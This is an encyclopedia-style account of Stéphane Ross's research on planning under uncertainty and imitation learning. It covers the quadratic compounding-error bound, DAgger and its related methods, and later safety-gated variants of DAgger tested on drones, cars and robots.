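# Stéphane Ross, DAgger and compounding errors in imitation learning

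## Ross's early work and the quadratic error bound (2006–2010)

Stéphane Ross is a machine learning researcher best known for his work on imitation learning, in which a program learns a task by copying an expert. In 2010 he and Drew Bagnell of Carnegie Mellon University showed that small copying errors can add up much faster than in proportion to the length of the task. A year later they and Geoffrey Gordon published DAgger, a training method in which the expert labels the situations the learner itself gets into. Ross later worked on self-driving cars at Google and Waymo.

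Ross completed a bachelor's degree in 2006 at Laval University in Quebec, where he worked in Brahim Chaib-draa's laboratory. According to VideoLectures' *Stephane Ross*, a biography in his own words, he then took a master's degree at McGill University under Joelle Pineau, finishing in the summer of 2008. He did his doctorate at Carnegie Mellon's Robotics Institute and defended his thesis, *Interactive Learning for Sequential Decisions and Predictions*, in June 2013, with Bagnell as committee chair. His dblp bibliography page, *Stéphane Ross*, lists seven conference papers and a journal article from 2006 to 2008, and all but the first concern planning or learning under uncertainty.

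### Planning with incomplete knowledge

Most of that early work uses the partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), a mathematical model of an agent that must act without fully observing its situation. For example, a robot with a perfect map of a building may still be unable to tell which of two similar corridors it is in. A POMDP has states, actions, observations, and a reward for each action in each state. A state describes everything about the world at one moment that matters to the decision. The model also includes the probability of each next state after an action and of each observation in the resulting state.

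To cope with this, the agent keeps a belief state: a probability for every state, given all that it has done and observed so far. After action a and observation z, Bayes' rule turns the old belief b into a new one, b′:

b′(s′) ∝ Pr(z | s′, a) · Σₛ Pr(s′ | s, a) b(s)

The sum gives the probability of each state after the action, and the factor in front of it gives more weight to states that fit the observation. Suppose the robot assigns each corridor a probability of 50%, and a sensor that is right 80% of the time indicates the left one. The probability of "left" rises to 80%, and a second, independent reading that agrees raises it to 94%.

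A plan for a POMDP therefore maps beliefs to actions. Ross, Pineau and colleagues (2014) note in *Online Planning Algorithms for POMDPs*, a survey that first appeared in 2008, that finding the best plan is PSPACE-complete for a finite number of steps (as hard as anything a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory) and undecidable for an infinite number. Offline methods compute an approximate plan in advance for every possible situation, which often takes more than an hour on a large problem and has to be redone after even a small change in the environment. An online planner waits until it has to act, then searches forward from its current belief only, through the actions it could take and the observations that might follow. The drawback is that it has to search in real time.

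The survey recommends combining online and offline methods. A quick, rough offline solution estimates how good the situations at the edge of the online search are, so the search can stay short. In tests on two large problems, the best online methods matched leading offline ones with a fraction of the computation by expanding the possible futures that were both likely and poorly understood.

All of this assumes that the agent knows the two tables of probabilities. The Bayes-adaptive POMDP, which Ross, Chaib-draa and Pineau introduced in 2007, drops that assumption. The agent starts with a prior distribution over the possible tables and updates it by counting which transitions and observations occur. Because the agent cannot see the states, it cannot be certain of the counts, so the model treats them as part of the hidden state. A single planning problem then covers uncertainty about both the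 probabilities and the current state, and an action can be worth taking just for the information it provides. But the counts can grow without limit, so the number of states is infinite. *A Bayesian Approach for Learning and Planning in Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes*, the longer journal version by Ross, Pineau and colleagues (2011), proved that a finite version can closely approximate the full model. It also tested approximate algorithms on three problem domains, two of them small.

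In these models, an agent's actions determine what data it sees next. Ross's work at Carnegie Mellon applied that fact to imitation learning, where standard practice ignored it.

### Learning to drive by watching

Following a road is easy to demonstrate but difficult to program by hand. In 1989 Dean Pomerleau, also at Carnegie Mellon, built ALVINN (Autonomous Land Vehicle in a Neural Network) to learn from demonstrations. He drove a vehicle named NavLab while a computer recorded coarse camera images and his steering angles. He then trained a small neural network to predict the angle from the image, and used it to steer the vehicle. Bagnell (2015), in *An Invitation to Imitation*, calls this the seminal work of the field.

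The terms of the later theory apply well to ALVINN. The state is whatever the learner observes, here the camera image. A policy, written π, is a rule that maps each state to an action, here a steering angle. The expert, whose policy is π*, is the human driver. The horizon T is the number of decisions in one run of the task. Each decision has a cost between 0 and 1 (for example, 1 for being off the road), and J(π) is the expected total cost of running π for T steps. Behavior cloning, the simplest way to get a policy, is ordinary supervised learning on a recording of the expert's states and actions, with no further interaction.

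Supervised learning assumes that training and test examples are independent and identically distributed (i.i.d.), meaning that each is drawn separately from one fixed distribution. A program that sorts photographs roughly satisfies this assumption, because mislabeling one photograph doesn't affect which one comes next. A steering policy's errors, however, change the images it sees next. If it turns slightly too far left, the next image shows the road from an unusual angle. The expert rarely drove there, so the training data contain few such images, and the policy is more likely to err again. The car then drifts to the edge of the road, where training data are even scarcer.

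Bagnell describes a case that isolates the cause. Ross trained a linear model to steer a kart in the racing game Super Tux Kart, using screenshots of a person's driving, and the kart soon left the track. A linear model is adequate for this game, and the training set was large enough that error on held-out recordings of the expert was close to training error. The policy was good by the usual tests of supervised learning, yet it failed three or four times a lap. More laps of expert driving did not help, because good laps are much alike and none of them shows how to get back from the edge of the track.

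Bagnell argues that there are too many situations to collect images of them all, and that a limited model may be unable to do well on all of them anyway. A learned policy can reasonably be expected to perform well on average in the states that actually come up, which are the states its own actions lead to.

### The T²ε bound

Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, put a number on the damage. Let ε be the per-step error: the probability that the learner's action differs from the expert's in a state drawn from the expert's own runs, averaged over the T steps. This is what behavior cloning minimizes and what a held-out test measures. One might hope for about Tε mistakes in a run. The theorem guarantees only that

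J(π) ≤ J(π*) + T²ε.

The proof considers the learner's first mistake. As long as the learner has matched every action of the expert, it is in states the expert would have reached, where the error rate ε applies. The chance of a mistake somewhere in the run is at most the sum of the chances at each step, which is Tε. If there is no mistake, the learner's cost equals the expert's. After a mistake, the training data provide no guarantee, and the worst outcome is a cost of 1 at every step, or T in total. The expected extra cost is therefore at most Tε times T, or T²ε.

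This worst-case bound cannot be improved without further assumptions. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2011) restate the theorem in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* and point out that it is tight, citing an example from the 2010 paper in which the learner's cost is (1 − εT)J(π*) + T²ε. If the expert never incurs a cost, this equals T²ε, the same as the bound.

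They also credit an earlier example, which Matti Kääriäinen presented at a workshop in 2006. It concerns a program that labels a sequence one item at a time, using the previous label as a clue to the next. In training the previous label is always the correct one. In use it is the program's own guess. Kääriäinen showed that a program with error rate ε in training can make, on average,

T/2 − [1 − (1 − 2ε)^(T+1)]/(4ε) + 1/2

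mistakes over T items. The same expression comes out of a simple chain in which, at each item, the program switches from right to wrong or from wrong to right with probability ε. While Tε is small, the total grows like T²ε. On very long sequences it approaches T/2, which for a choice between two labels is no better than tossing a coin.

Suppose a learner has a per-step error of 0.001 and never recovers from a mistake, so a mistake adds a cost of 1 at that step and at every later one. The chance of having gone wrong by step t is 1 − 0.999^t, and summing this over all T steps gives the expected cost. This is about 4.9 for T = 100 and 18.8 for T = 200, so doubling the horizon nearly quadruples the cost. If something corrects each mistake immediately, the same error rate gives expected costs of only 0.1 and 0.2.

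The bound gives 10 and 40 for these two horizons, roughly double the cost in the example, because it allows for the possibility that every mistake happens at the start and affects the whole run. At T = 1,000 it reaches 1,000, the maximum cost for any policy, and for longer runs it still holds but is uninformative. Bagnell suggests treating T as an effective horizon, the length of time over which one mistake can keep causing harm. A long drive with many chances to recover may then count as a short task.

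Later theorists have narrowed the conditions under which error grows quadratically, but *Efficient Imitation Under Misspecification* (2025) still treats this growth as the central weakness of behavior cloning.

### Two remedies

Ross and Bagnell proposed two algorithms in the same paper. In both, the learner influences which states the expert labels, and the expert must be available throughout training.

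Forward training learns a separate policy for each time step. The first policy learns from the expert's actions in the starting states. The learner then runs this policy for one step and hands control to the expert, whose actions in the resulting states train the second policy. In general, policy t learns from the expert's actions in the states that the previous t − 1 policies produce, including those caused by their errors. If an early policy tends to drift left, the expert steers back to the right, and the later policies learn to do the same. Each policy therefore encounters the same distribution of states in use as it did in training.

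The guarantee that follows depends on the recovery cost u, the most that one wrong action can add to the expected cost of the rest of the task if the expert takes over afterwards:

J(π) ≤ J(π*) + uTε,

where ε is now the error rate in the learner's own states. To prove it, start from a run in which the expert makes every decision and hand the steps over to the learner one at a time. Each handover adds at most u times the chance of a mistake at that step, and there are T of them. When the expert can undo a mistake within a few steps, u is a small constant and the cost grows in proportion to T. When a mistake is irreversible, u can be as large as T, and the bound is quadratic again. No amount of training on the right states helps a driver who is already over the cliff.

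Forward training is hard to use in practice. One lap of the kart game takes about 1,000 decisions, so it would require about 1,000 policies, each trained after the one before. If training stops halfway, there are no policies for the second half of the lap. The method also can't handle tasks with no fixed length.

The second algorithm, SMILe (Stochastic Mixing Iterative Learning), trains policies that can act at any time step. It resembles SEARN, an older method that Daumé, Langford and Marcu (2009) described in *Search-based Structured Prediction*. SEARN was designed for problems whose answer has many interdependent parts, such as assigning a part of speech to every word of a sentence, and it treats the answer as a series of decisions. Its initial policy reads the correct labels off the training data. In each round, SEARN runs the current policy, tries every possible action at each decision,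 and completes the sequence to measure how much worse the result is than with the best action. It then trains a classifier on these differences. The new policy uses this classifier with a small probability β at each decision and the old policy otherwise. After enough rounds, SEARN removes what is left of the initial policy, which cannot work on new sentences because it needs the correct labels.

Small steps make the guarantee possible because each new classifier changes the distribution of states only slightly. They also increase the number of rounds the theory requires. The proof uses β = 1/T³ and 2T³ ln T rounds, which is about nine million for a sequence of 100 items. Daumé and colleagues call these choices pessimistic and in practice tune β on held-out data.

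SMILe adapts the scheme to imitation. The expert makes every decision at first. In round n, SMILe trains a new policy to copy the expert in the states that the current mixture reaches, then transfers a probability of α(1 − α)^(n−1) from the expert to the new policy. After n rounds the expert still acts with probability (1 − α)^n. At the end, SMILe drops the expert and rescales the remaining probabilities. For some classes of problems, this makes cost grow nearly linearly in T, with α on the order of 1/T² and a number of rounds on the order of T² log T. SEARN's proof requires far more rounds, but even this number is too large to be practical with a human expert.

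The product of all this is a lottery. At every step the controller picks one of its policies at random, and some of them are bad. The weights make matters worse: with α = 0.1 and 20 rounds, the first policy, which has seen only the expert's states and is therefore plain behavior cloning, gets about 11% of the draws, and the twentieth gets 1.5%. (SEARN's update has the opposite effect and favors the newest classifier.)

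Ross and Bagnell reported that SMILe did better than behavior cloning on Super Tux Kart and a version of Super Mario Bros. In the Mario game, the cloned policy often got stuck against obstacles because the expert, a planning program, always jumped well before reaching them and so never showed how to get free. SMILe's training runs reached those spots, and its policies learned to get out. On the kart track, Ross, Gordon and Bagnell ran SMILe with α = 0.1 for 20 rounds, and the kart still fell off about twice a lap. They attributed this partly to SMILe's random choice of policy at each step. At five steering decisions a second, it chose its first policy, the cloned one, about once every two seconds.

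## DAgger and its extensions (2011–2016)

DAgger (Dataset Aggregation) keeps SMILe's central idea of having the expert label the states the learner reaches, but drops the random mixing of policies. Instead, Ross and colleagues added each round's data to one dataset and trained a single policy on all of it.

### The algorithm

DAgger works as follows:

1. Let the current policy perform the task for T steps, once or several times. In the first round there is usually no policy yet, so the expert performs it.
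2. Ask the expert for the right action in every state that came up.
3. Add these labeled states to the data from all earlier rounds.
4. Train a new policy on the whole dataset by ordinary supervised learning.
5. Repeat from step 1. After N rounds, test the policies on new runs and return the best one.

DAgger's first round is plain behavior cloning, and later rounds add expert labels for the situations the learned policy gets into. Suppose the cloned policy lets a kart drift toward the right edge of the track. The expert watches and moves a joystick to the left, which labels the images but does not steer the kart. The kart continues to follow the learned policy and may well fall off. The next policy trains on those labeled images along with the expert's original laps, and if it overcorrects and drifts left, the following round collects images of the left edge.

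DAgger has an optional setting, β, that lets the expert share control during data collection. At each step of round i, the system executes the expert's action with probability βᵢ and the learner's action otherwise. The expert labels every state in either case. Early policies, trained on little data, make many mistakes and can spend a whole run in states that a better policy would never visit. Sharing control with the expert avoids wasting labels on those states. One schedule halves β every round, so the expert controls all of the first round, half of the second and a quarter of the third. The theory requires only that the average of β over all rounds approach zero. In the simplest version, the expert controls only the first round, which leaves nothing to tune except the supervised learner.

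### From no regret to a good policy

DAgger's guarantee comes from the theory of online learning. In each round, an online learner commits to a choice, then sees a loss function that scores every possible choice, and incurs the loss of the one it made. The loss functions can change arbitrarily between rounds, and an adversary may even choose them. The learner's average regret, γ_N, is its average loss over N rounds minus that of the best fixed choice in hindsight. A no-regret learner is one whose average regret falls to zero as N grows. The simplest strategy, "follow the leader", is to always make the choice with the lowest total loss over the rounds so far.

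In DAgger the choices are policies, and each round of data collection gives one loss function. The loss ℓᵢ(π) is the average disagreement between policy π and the expert in the states that round i's policy, πᵢ, reaches. Retraining on all the data so far means picking the policy with the lowest total of these losses, which is follow the leader. Unusually, the learner's own choice of policy determines the loss function it faces, but the theory still applies because it makes no assumption about where the losses come from.

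The rest of the argument is short. Take the simplest version, where the expert's share of the driving is zero after the first round. The loss that πᵢ incurs in its own round, ℓᵢ(πᵢ), is its error rate in its own states, exactly the quantity that behavior cloning fails to control. By the definition of regret,

(1/N) Σᵢ ℓᵢ(πᵢ) ≤ ε_N + γ_N, where ε_N = min over π of (1/N) Σᵢ ℓᵢ(π).

The best of the N policies is at least as good as their average, so at least one has an error rate of no more than ε_N + γ_N in the states it reaches itself. The uTε bound from forward training then applies to that policy. For losses that are strongly convex (curved upward everywhere by at least some fixed amount), γ_N shrinks roughly like 1/N, so a number of rounds roughly proportional to uT gives

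J(π) ≤ J(π*) + uTε_N + O(1),

where O(1) is a constant that does not grow with T. The guarantee also holds if one draws a policy at random from the N at the start of a run and keeps it to the end, which is how *Agnostic Interactive Imitation Learning* (2023) restates the theorem. SMILe draws again at every step.

When the expert takes some of the actions, the states in the data differ slightly from those the learner would visit alone. The chance that the expert acts at least once in a T-step run is at most Tβᵢ, so the difference becomes small once βᵢ is well below 1/T. If β halves every round and T = 1,000, βᵢ falls below 1/T in the eleventh round. The earlier rounds count for less in the average as the number of rounds N grows.

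### What the guarantee depends on

ε_N is the error rate of the best single policy in the learner's class on the pooled states from all rounds. It is not the ε of behavior cloning, which covers only the expert's states, and it can be larger. A simple steering rule that fits a hundred good laps may be unable to fit the recoveries from both edges as well. If no policy in the class fits the pooled data, the bound still holds but promises little.

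The expert must also be able to give the right action in any state the learner reaches, including states the expert would never have entered. The learner must also be no-regret. Ross and colleagues acknowledge that this is a stronger requirement than that of SEARN and SMILe, which need only a classifier with a low error rate. Linear models with a standard penalty on large weights meet it, but the losses of neural networks are generally not convex, so the theorem does not directly cover them. *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (2021) points out that all formal work on imitation up to then also assumed that the task comes in repeated episodes of finite length and that the learner can restart in an identical copy of the environment.

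The theory is weaker on the number of rounds. The estimate of about uT rounds assumes unlimited data in every round. With a fixed number of runs per round, the proof requires on the order of u²T² rounds. For a kart lap of 1,000 decisions, that is about a million rounds even if u is 1. Ross and colleagues thought a finer analysis might reduce this to roughly T rounds, and they used 20 in their experiments.

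As with forward training, DAgger's gain over behavior cloning depends on the recovery cost u. With T = 1,000 and an error rate of 0.001 for both methods, each measured on its own training states, the behavior cloning bound allows an extra cost of 1,000. If the expert can always repair a mistake at a cost of 5, DAgger's bound allows 5, plus the constant. If mistakes are irreversible, u is about 1,000, and so is DAgger's bound. If the cost of a run is the number of disagreements with the expert, u is at most 1.

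### The 2011 experiments

Ross and colleagues tested DAgger on two video games and a handwriting task. In the kart-racing game, the track floats in space, so the kart can fall off anywhere. The policy was a linear function of the colors in a 25-by-19-pixel version of the screen, and each round added one lap of data. With DAgger, the kart almost never fell after 5 rounds and did not fall at all after 15. SMILe's kart still fell after 20 rounds, and behavior cloning did not improve with more laps. DAgger's policy also steered more smoothly than SMILe's. All the methods used the same kind of linear model, so the difference came from the training data and from how each method combined its policies.

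In the harder Mario game, the policy had to decide every fifth of a second which of four buttons (left, right, jump and speed) to press, based on 27,152 binary features of recent images and actions. The expert, a planning program, could read the game's internal state and simulate the future exactly, so some of its choices probably depended on things the learner could not detect. The stages were fairly easy for a person and averaged about 4,250 units long. After 20 rounds of 5,000 examples each, DAgger's Mario traveled about 3,000 units before dying, finishing or running out of time. That was farther than Mario traveled with SMILe, or with SEARN at any of the ten step sizes tested.

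In the Mario tests, halving β, the expert's share of control, each round gave 3,030 units, against 2,980 when the expert stopped after the first round. Ross and colleagues suggest that without help, early policies filled the dataset with images of Mario stuck in one place, and that occasional expert actions freed him and made the data more varied. The gain was small, however, and too much help slowed learning. When β fell by only a tenth each round, performance was still rising at the end of the 20 rounds.

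In the handwriting experiment, the program read words one letter at a time from left to right, using its guess for the previous letter to help predict the next. The correct spelling served as the "expert", so no extra labeling was needed. The dataset had about 6,600 words with 52,000 letters, and the researchers trained on nine tenths of it and tested on the remaining tenth, rotating which tenth was held out. A classifier that looked at each letter alone got 82% of them right. Also using the previous letter, with the correct one always supplied in training, raised accuracy to 83.6%. DAgger reached 85.5% by training on the program's own guesses, which accounted for more than half of the total gain from context.

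In handwriting recognition, SEARN at its best setting did about as well as DAgger, but SEARN and SMILe were both clearly worse when they changed the policy in small steps. Even SEARN's most aggressive version, which replaces the whole policy every round, performed well, although it was unstable in Mario. Ross and colleagues explain that only a small part of the handwriting input, the previous letter, depends on the policy. The other 128 inputs are pixels, which the program's guesses don't affect.

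The DAgger paper appeared in 2011 at AISTATS, a conference on artificial intelligence and statistics. It did not receive one of the conference's *Notable Paper Awards*, which went to seven of that year's more than 270 submissions. Paper Digest's *Most Influential AISTATS 2011 Paper* (2026) ranked it third.

### Two cliffs

DAgger weights all disagreements with the expert equally. Ross and Bagnell (2014), in *Reinforcement and Imitation Learning via Interactive No-Regret Learning*, illustrate the problem with a learner driving along the edge of a cliff. Once it goes over, nothing the expert does matters. If the expert's label from then on is always "straight ahead", the learner can copy it very easily. A policy that stays on the road but disagrees with the expert in 5% of 1,000 states has 50 disagreements, while a policy that drives off the cliff at once and then holds the wheel straight might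 have only one. By DAgger's measure, the second policy is better. This is the case of large u again, where the bound permits a disaster because a single disagreement can ruin the whole run.

Their remedy, AggreVaTe (Aggregate Values to Imitate), trains on the consequences of actions. The learner runs its current policy up to a randomly chosen moment and tries an action. The expert then takes over until the end of the task. Each training example records the state, the time, the action and the total cost from that moment on, known as the expert's cost-to-go. As in DAgger, the examples from all rounds go into one dataset. A simple way to use them is to train a model to predict the cost-to-go of each action in each state, then choose the action with the lowest prediction. An action that sends the car over the edge now has a very high cost, because even the expert can't recover from it.

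After many rounds, with a no-regret learner, the guarantee becomes

J(π) ≤ J(π*) + Tε_class.

Here ε_class is the average excess cost-to-go, over the pooled data, of the actions chosen by the best policy in the class, compared with the best action in each state. The recovery cost u no longer appears as a separate factor because the training examples already include each mistake's effect on the cost-to-go. A fatal error does as much harm as before, but training now favors a policy that makes fifty harmless errors over one that makes a single fatal error.

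AggreVaTe collects data more slowly than DAgger. One lap of the kart game gives DAgger about 1,000 labels but gives AggreVaTe only one cost estimate. Ross and Bagnell suggest training with DAgger until the policy is reasonable, then refining it with a few rounds of AggreVaTe. In tasks such as labeling sentences, a program can often compute the expert's cost-to-go quickly. SEARN's users already commonly took the shortcut of letting the expert, instead of the current policy, finish the sequence after each trial action. AggreVaTe's analysis explains why this shortcut works.

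The other cliff example shows where AggreVaTe itself fails. Two roads lead to the goal, a short, narrow one with a drop on both sides and a longer, safe one. The expert takes the narrow road and drives it perfectly. No policy in the learner's class can do that, but some could drive the safe road. At the fork, AggreVaTe estimates the cost of each turn by letting the expert finish the drive, so the narrow road has the lower estimated cost. The learned policy takes it and eventually falls off. The expert's cost-to-go is useful for choosing actions only if the learner can then do nearly as well as the expert.

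Ross and Bagnell also analyze the reverse arrangement, which they call No-Regret Policy Iteration. The starting states come from the expert or some other source of good states, and the learner's current policy finishes the run, so the costs reflect what the learner can do. This makes the method a form of reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from the costs of its own behavior. Its guarantee is strong only relative to policies that visit nearly the same states as the source. If the expert always takes the narrow road at the fork, the source contains no states from the safe road, so the guarantee is little help there.

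### Learning a model of the world

The same mismatch between training and use arises when a program learns to predict the world instead of copying an expert. Engineers often fit a model of how a machine responds to its controls, then compute the policy that would be best if the model were correct. The data come from some exploration procedure, such as watching an expert. In *Agnostic System Identification for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Ross and Bagnell (2012) explain that the model may be poor in places the procedure rarely visits. If it predicts better outcomes there than the machine would really get, the computed policy will steer the machine there.

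Their solution uses DAgger's loop to learn the model. In each round, half of the data collected comes from the exploration procedure and half from running the current policy on the real system. The learner refits the model to all the data so far, then uses the model to compute a new policy. No expert has to label anything, because the label for each state and action is the state that followed.

Earlier guarantees typically assumed that some model in the class describes the system exactly. This method is "agnostic", meaning it doesn't need that assumption. If the policy computation works well, the method either finds a policy about as good as any whose states the exploration data cover well, or shows that no model in the class fits the pooled data, in which case the engineer needs a better class. By contrast, a model fitted once to exploration data can have a low training error and still produce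 a bad policy.

Ross and Bagnell tested this on a simulated helicopter with 21 state variables and four controls. One task was to hover in noisy conditions, with and without a control delay that the linear model could not represent. The other was a "nose-in funnel", four full circles with the nose pointing at the center. They compared three sources of exploration data: noise added to the desired path, an expert controller, and the same controller with noise. DAgger reached good performance with all three on both tasks. Fitting the model once worked with only one source in each version of the hover task, and that source differed between the versions.

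In the hover task, DAgger's policy eventually outperformed the expert controller, which was computed from a linear approximation of the true dynamics near the hover point. Noise and delay kept pushing the helicopter far from that point, and DAgger fitted its linear model to the states the helicopter actually reached. An older method by Pieter Abbeel and Andrew Ng also refits the model repeatedly, but it uses expert data only in the first round, and its performance leveled off. DAgger's advantage seems to come from keeping half of the data exploratory in every round.

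### Related papers and the thesis

Several other papers extended the approach. A 2011 paper on "inference machines", by Ross, Bagnell and two colleagues, treated image understanding as a series of small predictions that build on each other. The Robotics Institute's abstract of Ross's thesis proposal mentions labeling 3D point clouds as one such task. "Stability Conditions for Online Learnability", by Ross and Bagnell, supports the claim that any sufficiently stable batch learner is also no-regret. ML Anthology's *Ross, Stephane* page lists three more papers. "Learning Policies for Contextual Submodular Prediction" (2013) is about choosing lists of items, such as news stories, where an item is worth less if it repeats what is already on the list. "Normalized Online Learning" (2013) makes online learners insensitive to the units of their inputs. "A Credit Assignment Compiler for Joint Prediction"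 (2016), written with Daumé, John Langford and others, lets a programmer write an ordinary program that makes a series of predictions, while the compiler handles the SEARN-style training automatically.

Ross's 2013 thesis brought together the work on imitation, reinforcement learning, system identification, structured prediction and lists, and added an experiment in which a real drone learned to avoid trees. In the abstract, Ross also makes a stronger claim than any in the papers. He states as a formal result that without some interaction, no learning algorithm can guarantee good performance in general.

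A simple example makes the claim plausible. Suppose the expert's laps look identical on two kart tracks, but at a spot near the edge that the expert never visits, steering left saves the kart on one track and sends it over the edge on the other. A learner trained only on recordings of these laps will behave the same way at that spot on both tracks, so it cannot be reliably right on both. More recordings wouldn't help, but asking the expert once at that spot would show the learner which way to steer. The claim is limited to what holds "in general" because a guarantee of this kind has to cover every possible task. Later theorists asked how often real tasks resemble these two tracks.

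## DAgger on real robots and its safer variants (2013–2026)

DAgger's first experiments took place mostly in video games, where a crash does no damage. For the drone experiment in his thesis, Ross and six colleagues used the method in a real forest to teach a small quadrotor to fly between trees using one cheap camera. They described the work in *Learning Monocular Reactive UAV Control in Cluttered Natural Environments* (Ross, Melik-Barkhudarov and colleagues, 2012) and presented it in 2013 at ICRA, a robotics conference.

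### A drone among trees

The drone, a Parrot ARDrone, weighed 420 g and streamed 320 by 240 pixel images to a separate computer, which sent back about ten commands a second. It flew at a fixed height and forward speed, so the policy only had to choose how fast to move left or right. The policy computed this speed as a weighted sum of about 6,100 numbers. Most of these described edges, texture and apparent motion in 105 overlapping windows of the image, and nine others described recent commands, sideways drift and change of heading.

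The human pilot avoided trees early, so recordings of his flights gave a cloned controller no hard, close-range turns to copy. In DAgger's later rounds, he entered these turns on a joystick while the drone flew under its own policy. The researchers first tried this indoors with plastic trees in 11 arrangements. After three rounds, the drone got through all 11 without the pilot's help.

They then ran three rounds of DAgger at each of two outdoor sites, with the drone on a light tether:

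| | Park | Dense forest |
|---|---|---|
| Tree density | 1 per 12 × 12 m | 1 per 3 × 3 m |
| Forward speed | about 1 m/s | about 1.5 m/s |
| Training flights | 1 km | 1.2 km |
| Test flights of the final policy | 800 m | 400 m |
| Distance per failure, all causes | about 50 m | about 40 m |
| Distance per failure, leaving out trees outside the camera's view, branches and leaves | about 120 m | about 120 m |
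| Human pilot | over 220 m without hitting a tree | about 80 m per failure |

In all, the drone avoided more than 680 trees over 3.4 km of flight, including training flights. The dense forest flights used a newer drone with a sharper camera, so comparing the two sites does not isolate the effect of tree density.

In the park, 31.7% of failures involved branches, leaves and other obstacles that are hard to see, and 29.3% came from the camera's narrow field of view. Typically the drone swerved around one tree, then swerved to avoid a second and hit the first, which was no longer in view. More labels could not fix this, since the policy had no information about the hidden tree. Ross and colleagues suggested a camera with a wider field of view or a short visual memory.

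In the dense forest, the second round's policy was slightly worse than the first round's, and the third was much better. This is consistent with DAgger's guarantee, which applies to the best policy from all the rounds, not to each new one. The experiment did not include a controller trained on an equal amount of the pilot's own flying, so it cannot show how much of the improvement came from having more data.

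### Problems for the pilot

Labeling a flight was harder than flying. The pilot could easily tell whether the drone should go left or right, but not how hard it should turn, because moving the joystick had no effect on the drone. He tended to move the joystick too far, and performance could drop quickly when the policy was trained on these labels. The researchers added a line to the video that slid sideways with the joystick and showed roughly where the drone would have gone.

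He also reacted late. If the drone suddenly turned toward a nearby tree, the images captured before he responded got the wrong labels. The researchers instead had him label recordings of the flights played at a third of their real speed.

The remaining problem was safety. DAgger needs labels for every state the current policy reaches, and a poor policy reaches the states just before a crash. The pilot was allowed to take over or force a landing, so the dataset lacked some of the states the theory requires. Ross and colleagues point out that the guarantee still holds if the learner can find a policy that stays inside the "safe" region, where the pilot does not need to step in. Such a policy never needs the missing labels. But if every policy in the class sometimes leaves that region, the measured error rate omits the most dangerous moments.

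### Deciding who acts

When the expert and the learned policy share control in the original DAgger, a weighted coin toss decides which of them acts at each step, however dangerous the situation. Later methods use a rule to decide instead.

**SafeDAgger** predicts the learner's mistakes. Zhang and Cho (2016), in *Query-Efficient Imitation Learning for End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, trained a second network to predict, from the camera image alone, whether the learner's steering differs too much from the expert's. The learner acts if the network predicts that

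‖π(s) − π*(s)‖² ≤ τ,

and otherwise the expert takes over. Only the states that the network flags as unsafe receive labels and enter the dataset, which saves the expert work.

They tested this in a racing simulator, using a program as the expert. On a steering scale from −1 to 1, they allowed a difference of 0.05 (τ = 0.0025), so about a fifth of the initial examples counted as unsafe. SafeDAgger and ordinary DAgger each added 70,000 labeled images over three rounds. DAgger sampled randomly from the images it collected, while SafeDAgger used only images from flagged states. SafeDAgger's policy improved faster, and after the third round it drove perfectly on three unfamiliar tracks. Even the original cloned policy drove perfectly when the second network could hand control to the expert, which it did 7% of the time on empty tracks and 11% in traffic.

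The method depends on the second network being right in unfamiliar states and on an expert who can take over instantly, which a program can do but a person can't without warning. In one further run, Zhang and Cho had the network predict the difference a second ahead and saw a similar trend.

**EnsembleDAgger** addresses a weakness in the rule itself. A learner may agree with the expert by luck in a state it knows nothing about. Menda, Driggs-Campbell and Kochenderfer (2018), in *EnsembleDAgger*, trained several networks on the same data and used their disagreement as a measure of doubt. The learner acts only if

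‖ā − a*‖² ≤ τ and σ² ≤ χ,

where ā is the networks' average action, a* is the expert's action, and σ² is the variance among the networks. The networks tend to agree where they have seen data and to diverge elsewhere.

Menda and colleagues tested the two conditions separately on a simulated pendulum, using ten networks, six rounds of training and 30 repetitions. A run failed if the pendulum left the region from which the expert could still bring it to its target position. With only the limit on uncertainty, no runs failed. With only the limit on difference from the expert, some runs failed at both thresholds tested, and the stricter threshold reduced failures but slowed learning. They found that this limit often let the learner act in dangerous states where it matched the expert by chance.

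EnsembleDAgger uses a state's unfamiliarity as a proxy for danger. That is reasonable if the expert keeps well away from danger, but some tasks, such as placing a glass on a crowded shelf, require getting close to it every time. The expert also has to supply an action at every time step, as *CubeDAgger* (2025) notes, so a human expert would again be steering without feeling the effect.

**HG-DAgger** (human-gated DAgger; Kelly, Sidrane and colleagues, 2018) solves that problem by letting the human decide when to take over. The learner drives until the human judges the situation unsafe. The human then steers back to safety and returns control. The method records labels only while the human is driving, so each label is an action whose effect the human could feel.

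Kelly and colleagues tested HG-DAgger on a real car that had to weave between simulated parked cars on a two-lane road. HG-DAgger, DAgger and behavior cloning all started from the same 10,000 expert labels, then received about 2,000 more in each of five rounds. In about a kilometer of test driving, the cloned policy left the road six times and had one collision. Over a similar distance, DAgger's policy left the road once and had one collision, while HG-DAgger's stayed on the road and had no collisions. The researchers caution that these numbers are too small to be more than suggestive. In simulation, where they could test more, HG-DAgger also learned faster and more steadily. DAgger became unstable in later rounds as the human's share of control fell, possibly because the controls felt delayed and the labels got worse.

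They also measured the networks' uncertainty whenever the human took over, and averaged the last quarter of these values to get a danger threshold. In simulation, the collision rate was 12 times lower when the car started in a state below this threshold than in one above it. They did not use the threshold to decide who drove.

HG-DAgger depends on an alert human who can spot danger and react in time, and the HG-DAgger paper advises against using it where that is impossible. DAgger's proof doesn't directly cover HG-DAgger, because the new data leave out the states in which the learner kept control. The learner's small errors go uncorrected if they never worry the human.

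### Limiting the interruptions

One person can watch one car, but not a warehouse full of robots. **ThriftyDAgger** therefore has the robot ask for help, within a budget. Hoque, Balakrishna and colleagues (2021), in *ThriftyDAgger*, combined EnsembleDAgger's measure of doubt, here called novelty, with an estimate of risk. The robot asks for help if

Novelty(s) > δ or Risk(s) > β,

where risk is 1 minus the estimated chance that the robot will complete the task from its current state (with later success counting for slightly less). The risk condition covers what EnsembleDAgger misses, such as a familiar but delicate moment when a ring is stuck against the peg it should slide over. The human keeps control until the robot's proposed action is close to the human's and the risk is below a stricter limit, which prevents control from switching rapidly back and forth.

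The user sets the budget as a fraction of time steps. With a budget of 1%, the method sets each threshold so that 1% of the states visited so far exceed it. The budget applies to novelty and risk separately. In the main experiment, novelty triggered requests in 1.15% of steps and risk in 0.79%, for a total of nearly 2%.

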